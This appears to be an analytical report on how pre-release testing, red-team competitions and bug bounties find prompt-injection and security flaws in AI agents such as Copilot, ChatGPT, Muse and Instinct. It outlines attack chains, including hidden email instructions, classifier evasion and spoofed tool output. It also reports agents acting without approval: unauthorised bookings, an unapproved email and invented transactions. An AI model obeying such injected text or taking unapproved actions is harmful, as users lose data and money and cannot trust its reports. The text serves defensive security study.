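Microsoft had defences against several stages of such an attack. A classifier checked for injected instructions, but the researchers evaded it by writing as if to a human reader. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise the form of link they used. A browser rule limited the addresses from which the answer could load content, but they got past it through a trusted Microsoft service. Someone had to find and combine all of these gaps, because any one working defence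 would have kept the employee's data inside the company, and ordinary office work would not produce that combination by accident.

The attack was also hard to notice. The email included an instruction to Copilot not to mention it, and the employee saw at most what looked like a broken image. Aim Labs reported the flaw privately in January. Microsoft began work on a fix in the spring and fully deployed it on its servers in May, and both disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

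Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system, although the only known attackers were the researchers. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw of this kind in the same product. In an attack from February 2024, a phishing email made Copilot collect sensitive information from the victim's inbox and hide it in a link. The victim still had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

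Aim Labs researchers were deliberately looking for a way in when they found EchoLeak. By the time they reported it, the product had been on general sale for more than a year and thousands of businesses were using it every day. It is unclear whether the gaps behind the flaw existed during the early-access programme, so we can't say that the first customers missed them.

### Flaws in ChatGPT after its release

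OpenAI's ChatGPT has had similar problems as it gained access to other services. ShadowLeak, a flaw that the security company Radware found in 2025, affected deep research, a mode that gathers material from many sources and writes a report. If a user had connected Gmail, hidden instructions in an email could make ChatGPT send personal information to an outside server. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data with hidden instructions*, the attack ran on OpenAI's own servers, where the user's firewall couldn't detect it, and the same attack could work through other connected services such as Google Drive and Outlook. Radware reported the flaw in June and OpenAI fixed it by early August, according to Hackread's *ShadowLeak Exploit Exposed Gmail Data Through ChatGPT Agent*. *HackedGPT*, from the security company Tenable, describes seven more weaknesses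 and attack techniques, including new forms of indirect prompt injection.

In September 2026, Check Point, also a security company, published a flaw that combined prompt injection with a more conventional mistake. ChatGPT runs each user's code in a container, a closed environment that isn't supposed to communicate with other users' containers or the open internet. But all the containers could reach the same internal service, which OpenAI had set up only to deliver software. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how one account's container could attach notes to items in that service and another account's container could read them moments later.

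An attacker still had to get an instruction into the victim's session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to do this. The victim could paste a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained one, or use a customised version of ChatGPT whose creator had hidden the instruction in its settings. One ordinary message from the victim then triggered the attack. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's question while also collecting a hidden task, reading data from the connected Gmail account and passing the result to the attacker's account.

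The only visible trace of the attack was a small label reading "Talked to Gmail", according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026). It appeared after ChatGPT had read the emails, too late to stop the theft. A very attentive user might have wondered why an unrelated question had involved her mailbox, but she couldn't have worked out where the data had gone. How much an attacker could take depended on which files, earlier messages and connected services the session could use.

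According to the Russian report *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (CNews, 2026), Check Point's researchers discovered the channel in June 2026 and published their work on 8 September. By the time they finished their report, the channel no longer worked, and OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the internal service. A good security review could have found the shared service before release, because finding it didn't require attacking a user. Ordinary testers had no such chance, because they don't write data into a chatbot's internal software supply and then log in from a second account to check for it.

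Developers find some of these flaws themselves. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) described another hidden route, through which a malicious prompt could send a user's messages and files to the internet. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem internally, and it had fully deployed a fix on 20 February, according to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026). Security companies publicise their discoveries, while a developer that finds a flaw first may never mention it, so the published cases exaggerate the share found by outsiders. They still show that serious flaws can remain in products with very many users, and that specialists are the ones who report them.

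Wide release gives these specialists access to the product and an audience for what they find. Atlas came out in October 2025, and that month Fortune (2025) reported that several social media users had shared successful injections against it, including one that worked through the user's clipboard. Nobody had hired them, but a demonstration against a famous new product gets attention that a flaw in an unknown beta wouldn't.

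### What open competitions find

Developers can give attackers a motive before launch. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and several AI developers as sponsors. The organisers built 44 scenarios in which an agent had simulated tools and a set of rules, such as a medical assistant that must not disclose other patients' records. Participants tried to make the agents break specific rules, either by talking to them directly or by planting instructions in material that the agents read. They attacked 22 models without knowing which model they were attacking, and received immediate feedback on each attempt. An automated judge assessed the results, and participants could appeal to human experts.

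Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Participants got every model to break its rules and achieved every type of harmful behaviour the organisers had chosen. The prizes came to $171,800, or less than three dollars per successful attack, not counting the cost of running the competition. The month-long beta of the email agent would involve a sixth as many tasks as the competition had attempts, and probably none of them would be an attack.

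The researchers report that indirect attacks, which use planted instructions, had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, such as unauthorised payments, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These rates are calculated per user session rather than per attempt, so they are higher than the 3.4% that follows from the totals. They measure how often determined attackers succeeded under the competition's rules, so they don't predict how often users will suffer an attack.

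The competition included several models that their developers hadn't yet released. Thousands of strangers could attack these models without putting any real user's data at risk, because the tools and accounts were simulated. A closed beta usually restricts both who can use a product and who can attack it, but a company can limit who uses the product for real work and still let anyone attack a copy of it.

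Attacks from one competition also help test later models. The researchers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, two of which weren't used in the competition. Within ten attempts per scenario, most models broke the rules in nearly all scenarios. Size and general ability had little to do with resistance, so a developer can't assume a more capable model will be safer.

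Dziemian and colleagues describe a later competition on the same platform, focused on indirect prompt injection. Over three weeks, 464 participants competing for $40,000 in prizes made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. All 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates do not show an improvement on the 27.1% of the earlier competition, because the scenarios, concealment rule and counting method all differed.

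The detection formula becomes useful again once people are attempting attacks. If attempts were independent, 34 would have a 95% chance of defeating the weakest model at least once, and about 600 would have the same chance against the strongest. A few diligent people could make that many attempts in a short time. But attempts aren't independent, because participants learn from failures and vary widely in ability. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. For this kind of defect, a company may gain more from finding ten skilled attackers than from inviting another thousand users.

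Open participation helps with that because a developer doesn't need to know in advance who the right ten are. In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model also grew roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts, whereas ordinary testing finds fewer new faults as it goes on. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so many of the later successes may have been variations on the same trick. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the participants were close to finding all the models' weaknesses.

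Some of the competition's rules made attacks easier than they would be in real life. Participants could see the conversation before the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would have to guess much of this, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single hostile message. But participants could plant only one text and couldn't change it after seeing the agent's response. A real attacker could try again, for example by sending a second email.

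Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection and other developers are sponsoring a three-week public bounty for injections against production agent harnesses, the software that surrounds the model in a finished agent. These harnesses are closer to what a beta tests than a model with simulated tools is, since flaws like EchoLeak and the one Check Point found depended on the surrounding software as much as on the model.

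### Anthropic's invited test and public challenge

None of these competitions compared open participation with an invited group. Two Anthropic tests come closer, though they concerned a different kind of attack, jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's safeguards. The safeguards were classifiers that blocked dangerous scientific information. Anthropic was looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would make the model answer a whole list of forbidden questions in detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the invited test, and Anthropic's announcement of the same name (2025) covers both that test and the public challenge that followed.

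| | Invited test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited from 800 applicants, of whom about 183 were active | 339 |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated work | 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417 | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions to unlock | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | Automatic grading during the challenge |
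| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

In the public challenge, nobody got answers to all eight questions during the first five days. Four entrants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another had come close to one. If the challenge had ended after five days, the classifiers would have appeared completely successful.

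The invited experts and the public attacked different systems, so the public's success doesn't show that the experts had missed something. The prototype in the invited test refused about 44% of the requests that people normally send to Claude, which is far too many for a product. Anthropic then reworked the classifiers to refuse much less and built the public challenge around chemical weapons alone. The less strict safeguards may have been easier to defeat, and the public needed answers to fewer questions. The automatic grader also gave the public faster feedback than the invited testers had or a real criminal would get.

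The amount of work doesn't explain the difference, since the estimates overlap and the central estimate is higher for the invited group. The greater number and variety of participants may have helped, but the tests can't separate their effect from that of the changes to the system and the rules. The tests support only the narrower claim that the company could infer little from a clean result, after several thousand hours of work by a selected group, about what other people would do to the next version within a week.

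The invited test exposed a fault in how Anthropic had connected the classifiers. The system could continue for up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged an answer as harmful, which made one report seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Participants also extracted partial answers, and the most successful of them obtained fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic chose that goal because someone trying to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps, but an attacker needs to succeed only once against an agent with access to a bank account.

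For a later version of the system, Anthropic used several kinds of attackers, none of whom were there to use the product for everyday work. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank red-teamers supported by HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, as well as the British and American government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI.

### Fixed tests and automated attackers

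A developer could instead run a list of known injections against the agent before each release, without human testers. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but the results can be badly misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate exceeded 90% against most of them. Two methods that try to keep a model focused on its user's request let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard test set, but more than 95% of the adapted ones. More than 500 people took part in a related competition and succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

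A beta in which the company plants harmless injections in consenting testers' inboxes would have the same problem. It would at least show how the agent behaves in real mailboxes and whether anyone notices. But a fixed set of planted messages would mainly show that the agent recognises those messages. Someone would have to do the work of a red-teamer and keep changing the messages in response to what the agent did.

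OpenAI has automated part of this work for Atlas. Its December 2025 post describes a language model that the company trained to attack the browser agent, using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and learns from success and failure. The attacker sends a candidate injection to a simulator, which returns a record of how the agent would reason and act in response. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before choosing a final version.

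In one example, the attacker planted an email that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email while working on the task and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI says the attacker could direct agents through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks and gave it to all Atlas users.

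If this result holds up, it is important because invited experts and the public both missed something a program could find. The attacking program has an advantage over any outsider because it has access to the agent's private reasoning. It can also make a huge number of attempts without any users, so a developer could run it before a closed beta begins. In this case, OpenAI announced the new class of attacks two months after releasing Atlas.

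But OpenAI doesn't say how many new strategies the program found, how often they worked or how much the new training helped, so nobody outside the company can compare it with human attackers. The program's success also depends on how closely the simulator resembles the real web. Nasr and colleagues wrote two months earlier that skilled people routinely outperformed the automated methods then available. The program may have narrowed that gap, but its findings are no reason to stop using people. The two approaches found different attacks, which suggests each would have missed some that the other found.

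### Can a closed beta include hired attackers?

A company running a closed beta should invite attackers along with ordinary users. For example, it could give fifty of a thousand places to experienced red-teamers, pay them for successful injections, and let them send hostile emails to accounts set up for the purpose. Unlike the participants in most competitions, they would attack the finished product with its actual connectors, and the company could fix what they found before launch.

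However, the company would find nearly the same injections with only the fifty attackers, and probably none with only the other 950 testers. Because the total number of testers is almost no indication of how well a product resists injection, a company that reports a successful closed beta should say how many people were trying to break the product, for how long and for what reward.

The attackers' pay also affects what they look for. Anthropic's invited testers earned money once an answer contained half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, for example by getting the model to write very long answers that mentioned enough of the expected points. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better rewards might have produced stronger attacks. If a company pays only for stolen emails, its attackers have little reason to report that they can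 delete appointments. Two days after the public challenge opened, it began offering a prize for the first universal jailbreak. Someone submitted one by the end of the week, though this might have happened without the prize.

Ordinary testers still help with this work, because their records show which services people connect, what they ask the agent to do and which actions they approve without reading. Testers who attack the product can use this information to build realistic targets. Without it, they might spend weeks on a feature that hardly anyone uses and overlook one that most people connect on the first day, such as a shared family calendar. The company could collect the same information after a wider release, but by then criminals could use the product too.

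## What did testing before launch find and miss in the personal agents Instinct and Muse?

Instinct and Muse are personal agents that read their users' mail, spend their money and write to other people in their name. Both reached their first outside users in 2026. Spear Street Technology, a San Francisco start-up, gave ordinary people access to Instinct by invitation and was still doing so in November. Meta tested Muse on its own staff and let invited security researchers attack it, then released it to the public on 8 September.

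### Instinct's private beta

Users contact Instinct by text message, WhatsApp or phone. Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale* reports that the company trained its model to operate a phone and a computer the way a person does, so the agent can also use services that have no API. Instinct can connect to the user's email, messages, location, audio and screen.

In August, testers complained that Instinct had summarised a user's emails after she withdrew its access, had sent an email without asking, and was easy to deceive with fraudulent messages (phishing). SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* reports these complaints, citing TechCrunch.

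The complaint about withdrawn access came from Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product. Three hours after she disconnected Instinct from her Google account, it sent her a summary of her emails. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, the connection was off and the agent was using copies it had made earlier. Libero Quotidiano reports that the agent said it had kept the messages in plain text for later searches. An AI agent's account of how it works is weak evidence, but the company's terms of service allowed it to keep using data it had already indexed unless the user followed a set procedure to have the data deleted.

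An engineer checking the disconnect button would have concluded that it worked. But it did not do what a user expected, and it took someone with a real mailbox and ordinary expectations to notice. A closed beta is well suited to finding this kind of defect.

Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported the unapproved email. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* records that the email was innocuous, but she said it broke her trust in the agent. No attacker caused the agent to send it. Spear Street Technology hasn't published its number of users, so outsiders can't calculate a rate from the August complaints.

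Ordinary testers usually miss attacks like those in the phishing complaint, so somebody presumably tried to deceive the agent on purpose. SC Media gives no details of the attempts, and the complaint therefore shows that the agent had a weakness but not how serious it was.

What counts as a defect depends partly on what the developer has decided the agent may do. Libero's *L'assistente AI Instinct e i rischi strutturali per la privacy degli utenti* reports that Instinct took one-time verification codes from incoming messages to complete sign-ups on other websites. Many users would want this, because otherwise the agent would have to stop and ask them at every login. But an agent that can find a code in Gmail can also read everything else in the inbox, as the privacy-compliance firm Captain Compliance points out. Meta, by contrast, wants to keep these codes away from its agent, and paid a researcher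 $90,000 for getting one past a filter.

Instinct revised its terms of service after the privacy complaints. HeadTopics' *Instinct KI als persönlicher Assistent* reports founder Noah Shinn's explanation that the beta is exclusive while the company adds computing capacity. If so, the company uses invitations at least partly to manage demand. On 2 November, Instinct couldn't reply on WhatsApp for part of the morning. NDTV Profit's *What Is Instinct?* (2026) quotes Shinn's public apology, in which he blamed a configuration error that had interrupted payments to a supplier and promised to keep users informed of such problems.

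The beta has also become less closed. From August each user could invite five others, and some of these invitations were sold on eBay although the service was free, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes' *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק*. By November people on the waiting list got in within a few hours to three days, and users could add the assistant to a group chat for everyone there to use. Shinn has claimed growth of 10% a day, which would turn a thousand users into 17,000 within a month, and transactions through the agent worth close to a billion dollars a year. He hasn't explained how he calculates these figures, but if they are roughly right, Instinct's testers are handling a lot of real money with a product its maker still calls a beta.

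### Muse before 8 September

The development of Muse, which Meta's engineers call Hatch, is better documented, thanks to Meta's own publications and leaks. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026), a vice president at Meta's AI laboratory, writes that he and his colleagues had used the agent since early in the year. They gave it access to their inboxes, calendars and a command line and let it run unattended, which "didn't always work out as planned". Meta also relied on red teaming and a private bug bounty. Sheasha mentions no trial with ordinary outside users, so Muse apparently went to the public without a closed beta in the usual sense.

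| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Meta's staff begin using the agent |
| About May | A researcher gets into the machines used for internal testing |
| Early July | A researcher finds Januscape, a flaw in the Linux code that runs virtual machines |
| 27 August | Meta's engineers begin an urgent effort to harden the system |
| 8 September | Meta releases Muse and opens the bug bounty to anyone |
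| About 22 September | Downloads reach 2.8 million |
| 25 September | The Information reports a flaw that could expose a user's emails and files |
| 20 October | Meta confirms that it has paused the sharing of conversations |
| 2 November | Meta publishes results from the bug bounty |
| Mid-November | Downloads have passed 10 million, and Reuters reports complaints by Meta's staff |

The researcher who got into the test machines received $300,000, the largest reward in the programme. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* describes the flaw, based on Meta's disclosure. A local proxy, a program that relays web traffic, added a header to the requests it passed on, and the login check trusted any request with that header. When Meta moved the system to a new set-up, it added a second layer of proxies, and requests from outside could then carry the trusted header too.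 The researcher used this to reach Meta employees' conversations, along with access tokens, which let a program act on an account. Meta shut the service down, fixed the check and stopped trusting requests because they appeared to be local. It hasn't disclosed how many machines were affected, what the tokens permitted or whether it revoked them.

Catching this flaw in May was a success, because by September it could have exposed customers instead of employees. Everyday use of the agent would probably not have revealed it, since an employee with a valid login has no reason to send a request without one. But staff use did put real conversations on the machines, which let the researcher show what an intruder would get. A test of the login check before the migration would have found nothing wrong, which is a good reason to keep having people attack a product while it is still changing.

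The other known discovery came much later, in the last weeks before Muse's launch. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta's engineers found several flaws that could let a program escape from its virtual machine, the simulated computer each user is given. These machines share physical hardware, so an escaped program can reach the hardware's operating system, and possibly other users' machines or Meta's own network. According to an anonymous source at Meta and internal documents, at least one flaw could have let a normal user read sensitive company databases. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, learned of the problem, and security teams worked nights and weekends on it.

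Several of the flaws were in the Linux software Muse depends on. Punto Informatico's *Muse usciva dalla macchina virtuale prima del lancio* identifies one of them as Januscape, which a researcher had found at the start of July. So some of the credit belongs to people who were examining Linux independently of the Muse tests. Meta's engineers restricted the parts of the system and the network addresses that an agent could reach.

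In an internal post of 18 September, three Meta executives wrote that this effort had begun on 27 August and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse came out less than two weeks after the effort began, so the work probably continued after the launch. Koebler's source complained of "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and said many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. This is one person's account, and Koebler notes that such a rush isn't necessarily unusual before a major release. Meta told him that it had hardened Muse through extensive internal testing and its bug bounty, and that this work was continuing. The episode shows that staff had used Muse for months before engineers dealt with flaws in the system's most important boundary.

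### Muse's safeguards

Sheasha expects Meta's agent to make mistakes and face attacks, and describes a system meant to limit the damage from both.

Within each virtual machine, the agent and its tools run in a container with its own file system. Even a program with full administrator rights inside the container has no special rights outside it. The passwords and tokens for the user's connected accounts are kept outside, and the agent never receives them. All the agent's external traffic passes through Sentinel, a program the agent can't override. Separate models and classifiers, also outside the container, check the main model's inputs and outputs for signs of prompt injection.

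The design is sensible because an attacker who fools Muse's model must still get the stolen data past Sentinel, and one who takes over the whole container still lacks the user's passwords. Instinct's published problems don't involve a comparable boundary. Instinct could still access Vo's emails after disconnection because its maker had chosen to keep copies.

The design also complicates testing, because someone has to get through the earlier layers to learn whether the later ones work, and ordinary users never do.

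### What outsiders found after the launch

In September, a researcher reported one such flaw through the bug bounty. It could let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, which holds their emails and files. The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* reported that Meta first classified the flaw as SEV-2, the third-highest of its five severity levels. Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%* calls SEV-2 the second-highest level, though both articles describe it as a significant incident. The Asianet article also reports that Meta confirmed a downgrade to SEV-3 and called the first rating a mistake.

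Meta had an argument for the lower rating, because an attack needed two actions from the user. The user first had to be led to ask Muse to process a link to a compromised page, for example to summarise it, and then had to choose "allow" in a window that contained a security notice. The protection this gives depends on how many people read such notices. Staff at a technology company are probably more careful than the public, so their experience is a poor guide to that. Meta evidently thought the warnings could be improved, because it made them clearer and more prominent.

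In the same month, Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle found a flaw in Muse's Mac app. TechRadar's *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* explains that an undocumented setting determined where the app sent voice commands for processing. An attacker could change it to send the commands to their own server, along with the token that gave access to the agent. They could then use the agent's connections to read the victim's messages or email. The attacker first needed malware on the Mac or some other access to it, and the user had to dictate commands. According to Asianet Newsable, Meta considered the risk low and fixed the flaw. Wardle argued that an intruder no longer needs elaborate spyware if an agent with access to everything is already installed.

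In October the security firm Claroc reported that when a user shared a conversation, Muse created a public page and put the conversation's title in the page's web address. Claroc found more than 6,800 of these addresses in publicly searchable databases that record the addresses computers look up on the internet. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links* reports that the researchers opened a few hundred and found, among other things, a loan application, an internal revenue review and a bank's fraud alert with part of an account number. They had expected the search to take real effort, but it took one query. Meta replied that the feature worked by letting anyone with the link open a shared page, and suspended the feature during a review.

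The weakness existed as soon as the first employee shared a conversation, and no advanced attack was involved. A specialist who looked at the link's address could have spotted it, but a small group of ordinary testers probably would not have, since each would have seen only that her link worked.

NebuSec, another security company, published the most elaborate attack in November. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* describes a chain of flaws that began with a specially written web page:

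1. Muse uses the Chromium browser to produce PDF files. When the agent exported the page, the researchers could run their own code inside its container.
2. A weakness in Sentinel let them send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server. They could also change what the agent remembered. The user saw no warning.
3. With flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, they broke out of the container and gained full control of the virtual machine. This gave them the login credentials that the agent itself couldn't see, and a way around Sentinel's restrictions.

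The researchers had used an automated system to develop the Linux exploits. All of this happened in a test environment, and they said Meta had repaired every flaw before they published. Elbalad News' *ثغرة خطيرة في مساعد ميتا ميوز* adds that Meta hadn't publicly confirmed the repairs and that it was unclear whether anyone's data had been accessed earlier. TechRadar reports no sign that criminals had used the chain.

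The protections inside the virtual machine failed one after another, although Meta had designed them expecting an attack. But an attacker would have gained control of only one user's machine. NebuSec didn't demonstrate access to the underlying hardware or to other customers. Meta's engineers had hurried in August to strengthen the boundary meant to prevent such access, but we can't conclude that their work stopped NebuSec, because the researchers may not have tried to go further. The result is consistent with Meta's claim that the design limits the damage.

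### Staff reports after the launch

Meta's employees kept reporting problems after 8 September. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen of their internal posts, many from a group where staff send complaints to the team that builds the agent. The Straits Times published the findings in *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. The posts describe three kinds of problem, with different evidence for each.

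One employee wrote that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Others reported that it told users about transactions that had never taken place, or invented prices for things they did buy, which cost them money. Meta called the examples it was shown isolated incidents but didn't dispute that they had happened. Like Instinct's unapproved email, these failures happened without an attacker, but they were more expensive.

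Other posts concern permissions. Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she didn't recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague had found that on Android phones, Muse had permission by default to read notifications, including the text of incoming messages. Reuters then worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, to test whether Muse could read Signal messages when asked. It read them through notifications on Android and through screenshots and Apple's tools for people with disabilities on a Mac, but failed on an iPhone.

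The access is therefore well established, and the dispute is about consent. Meta says Muse can enter other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant, and Google, which makes Android, also said people must deliberately grant access to notifications. But someone who allows an app to see notifications during set-up may not realise that an agent will read their private messages and act on them. Vo had a similar experience with Instinct, which did what its settings allowed, though Vo had understood them differently. Apple responded by restricting such access in its operating system, a fix that didn't depend on Meta.

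The most alarming posts concern messages that seemed to belong to other people. In November Muse added two bank balances, exact to the cent, to one employee's regular update about fishing weather. He had never connected a bank account or discussed banking with the agent, and he feared he was seeing someone else's balances. Colleagues received unrequested replies about childcare and career advice. Meta said that the model had hallucinated, or made up, many of these messages and that the company had already dealt with them. Reuters couldn't determine who was right.

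The recipient can't tell the two explanations apart. If Muse leaked another customer's balance, Meta has a serious fault in its conventional code and a breach of privacy, whereas an invented balance exposes nobody's data but means the agent is giving people false financial information. Exact figures don't prove a leak, because language models easily produce convincing numbers. The separate virtual machines make a mix-up less likely, but Sheasha writes that some data leaves them so that the main model can process it, and an error could conceivably occur then. Meta could check whether the balances match any customer's records. An outside tester can only report what she saw, so even an excellent beta report would leave most of the investigation to the developer.

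There is also reason to doubt Meta's reassurance. In late September, a member of the Muse team publicly described a similar complaint as a temporary glitch that was resolved the same day, but the message with the bank balances appeared more than a month later. Either the fix didn't cover every case or the later message had a different cause.

### The bug bounty's results

Meta's disclosure of 2 November gives totals for the whole bug bounty, including the private phase. Researchers had submitted more than 630 reports, and Meta accepted 64 of them, about one in ten. It paid about $1.2 million, a quarter of it to the person who had entered the test machines in May.

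eWEEK describes four more of the accepted findings. One researcher received $90,000 for a web page that imitated the messages of Muse's own browsing tool. The agent took the page's text for output from a trusted part of the system and carried out actions that its safeguards should have blocked, which is very close to the role confusion that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell studied in language models. Another $90,000 went to the person who got one-time passcodes past the email filter by formatting the text in a special way. Meta paid $50,000 for a flaw in the Android app, through which another app could load a hostile page and perhaps obtain its credentials, and $1,000 for a flaw in the Mac app's update mechanism that an attacker could use only with access to the computer.

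Meta says it has corrected all of these defects and that its classifiers now detect the imitation of the browsing tool and 100 variations of it. Testing those variations is better than only rerunning the original page, but they are still a fixed list. Nobody outside Meta has checked the result, and the company hasn't published how often the classifiers block harmless pages.

Meta paid $531,000 for the five described findings and about $670,000 for the other 59. Those 59 averaged about $11,000 each, so Meta must have considered many of them more than trivial. But only the flaw from May has a date. The other 63 could have come from invited researchers before the launch or from anyone in the eight weeks after it. At least one probably came after the launch, since the flaw that Meta first rated SEV-2 also came through the bounty.

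### Would a closed beta have helped Muse?

The table sorts the dated findings for both agents by time and class of defect. Instinct appears only in the middle column because it hasn't had a wide release.

| Class of defect | Before wide release | After wide release |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in conventional code | Muse: login check; escapes from virtual machines | Muse: Mac dictation; addresses of shared pages; NebuSec's chain |
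| Misbehaviour without an attacker | Instinct: email sent without approval | Muse: Airbnb booking; invented purchases and prices |
| Flaws that depend on an attacker deceiving the agent or its user | Instinct: phishing | Muse: malicious link, first rated SEV-2 |

NebuSec's chain belongs in the first row because, although it began with a hostile web page, the flaws that mattered were in the browser, Sentinel and Linux. The table leaves out Instinct's retained emails and Muse's access to notifications, which followed from design choices. It also leaves out the bank balances, which could belong in either of the first two rows.

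The table's empty cells may reflect a lack of public information rather than a lack of defects. It has no case of Muse misbehaving without an attacker before its launch, yet staff had used it for about eight months and Sheasha admits that things went wrong. Meta may have found and fixed dozens of such faults. Reuters reviewed posts written after the launch, and bug bounties don't usually pay for reports of faults like an unwanted holiday booking, so neither source was likely to reveal them. The public can therefore see much of what Muse's testing missed but little of what it found. Instinct's beta has produced public complaints, so more of its testing's findings are visible, but its remaining defects may only appear once anyone can use it.

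Muse's longer list also doesn't mean that Meta tested less well than Spear Street Technology. Muse has attracted more attention than Instinct. It has more than 10 million downloads, Meta offers researchers up to $300,000 for a flaw, and journalists have many worried employees to interview. The two agents also work differently, and their makers don't publish comparable information about them. With one product on each side and so many differences, the comparison can't isolate the effect of a closed beta.

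A closed beta with several thousand ordinary users would probably not have uncovered the virtual machine flaws, the dictation setting or NebuSec's chain, all of which took specialists to find. It might have turned up a malicious link by chance, but only if attackers had targeted so small a group. However, any tester with an Android phone and a private messaging app could have run into the confusion about Signal, which Meta's staff noticed without any special effort. Testers could also have encountered unwanted bookings and strangers' bank balances, if these are as frequent as the staff posts suggest. A beta in the summer could have given Meta time to change the default permissions before millions of people accepted them.

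Meta could show how well its private bounty worked by publishing the dates of the other 63 findings and the number of researchers in each phase. If invited researchers had already found most of the serious prompt injections by 8 September, that would be good evidence for letting selected attackers work on an agent before its release. There would be reason to open the bounty to everyone during testing if people Meta hadn't invited found nearly all of them after that date.

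## Were browser agents that were released in stages safer from prompt injection?

Browser agents are more alike than Instinct and Muse, so they allow a closer comparison. They all read web pages and can click, type and navigate in a browser where the user is logged in to her accounts, so a prompt injection can do similar damage in each. Three well-known browser agents reached outside users between July and October 2025, and their developers opened them to the public at very different speeds.

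| Product | First outside users | Later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Comet, from Perplexity | July 2025: paying subscribers and invited users | Later free to everyone |
| Claude for Chrome, from Anthropic | August 2025: 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | 24 November 2025: all Max subscribers; 18 December 2025: Pro, Team and Enterprise plans |
| Atlas, from OpenAI | October 2025: a broad public from the first day | |

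Futurism's *Caught in a Web* gives the launch months of Comet and Atlas. Of Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity, only Anthropic has said how many people it admitted at first. Comet probably had few early users because of its price, which Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue* put at $200.

### Claude for Chrome's pilot

Anthropic tested its extension against prompt injection before any outsider could use it. *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, an updated version of the August announcement, reports 123 test cases in 29 attack scenarios. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking after reading a message that seemed to come from the user's employer, which requested the deletion for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary.

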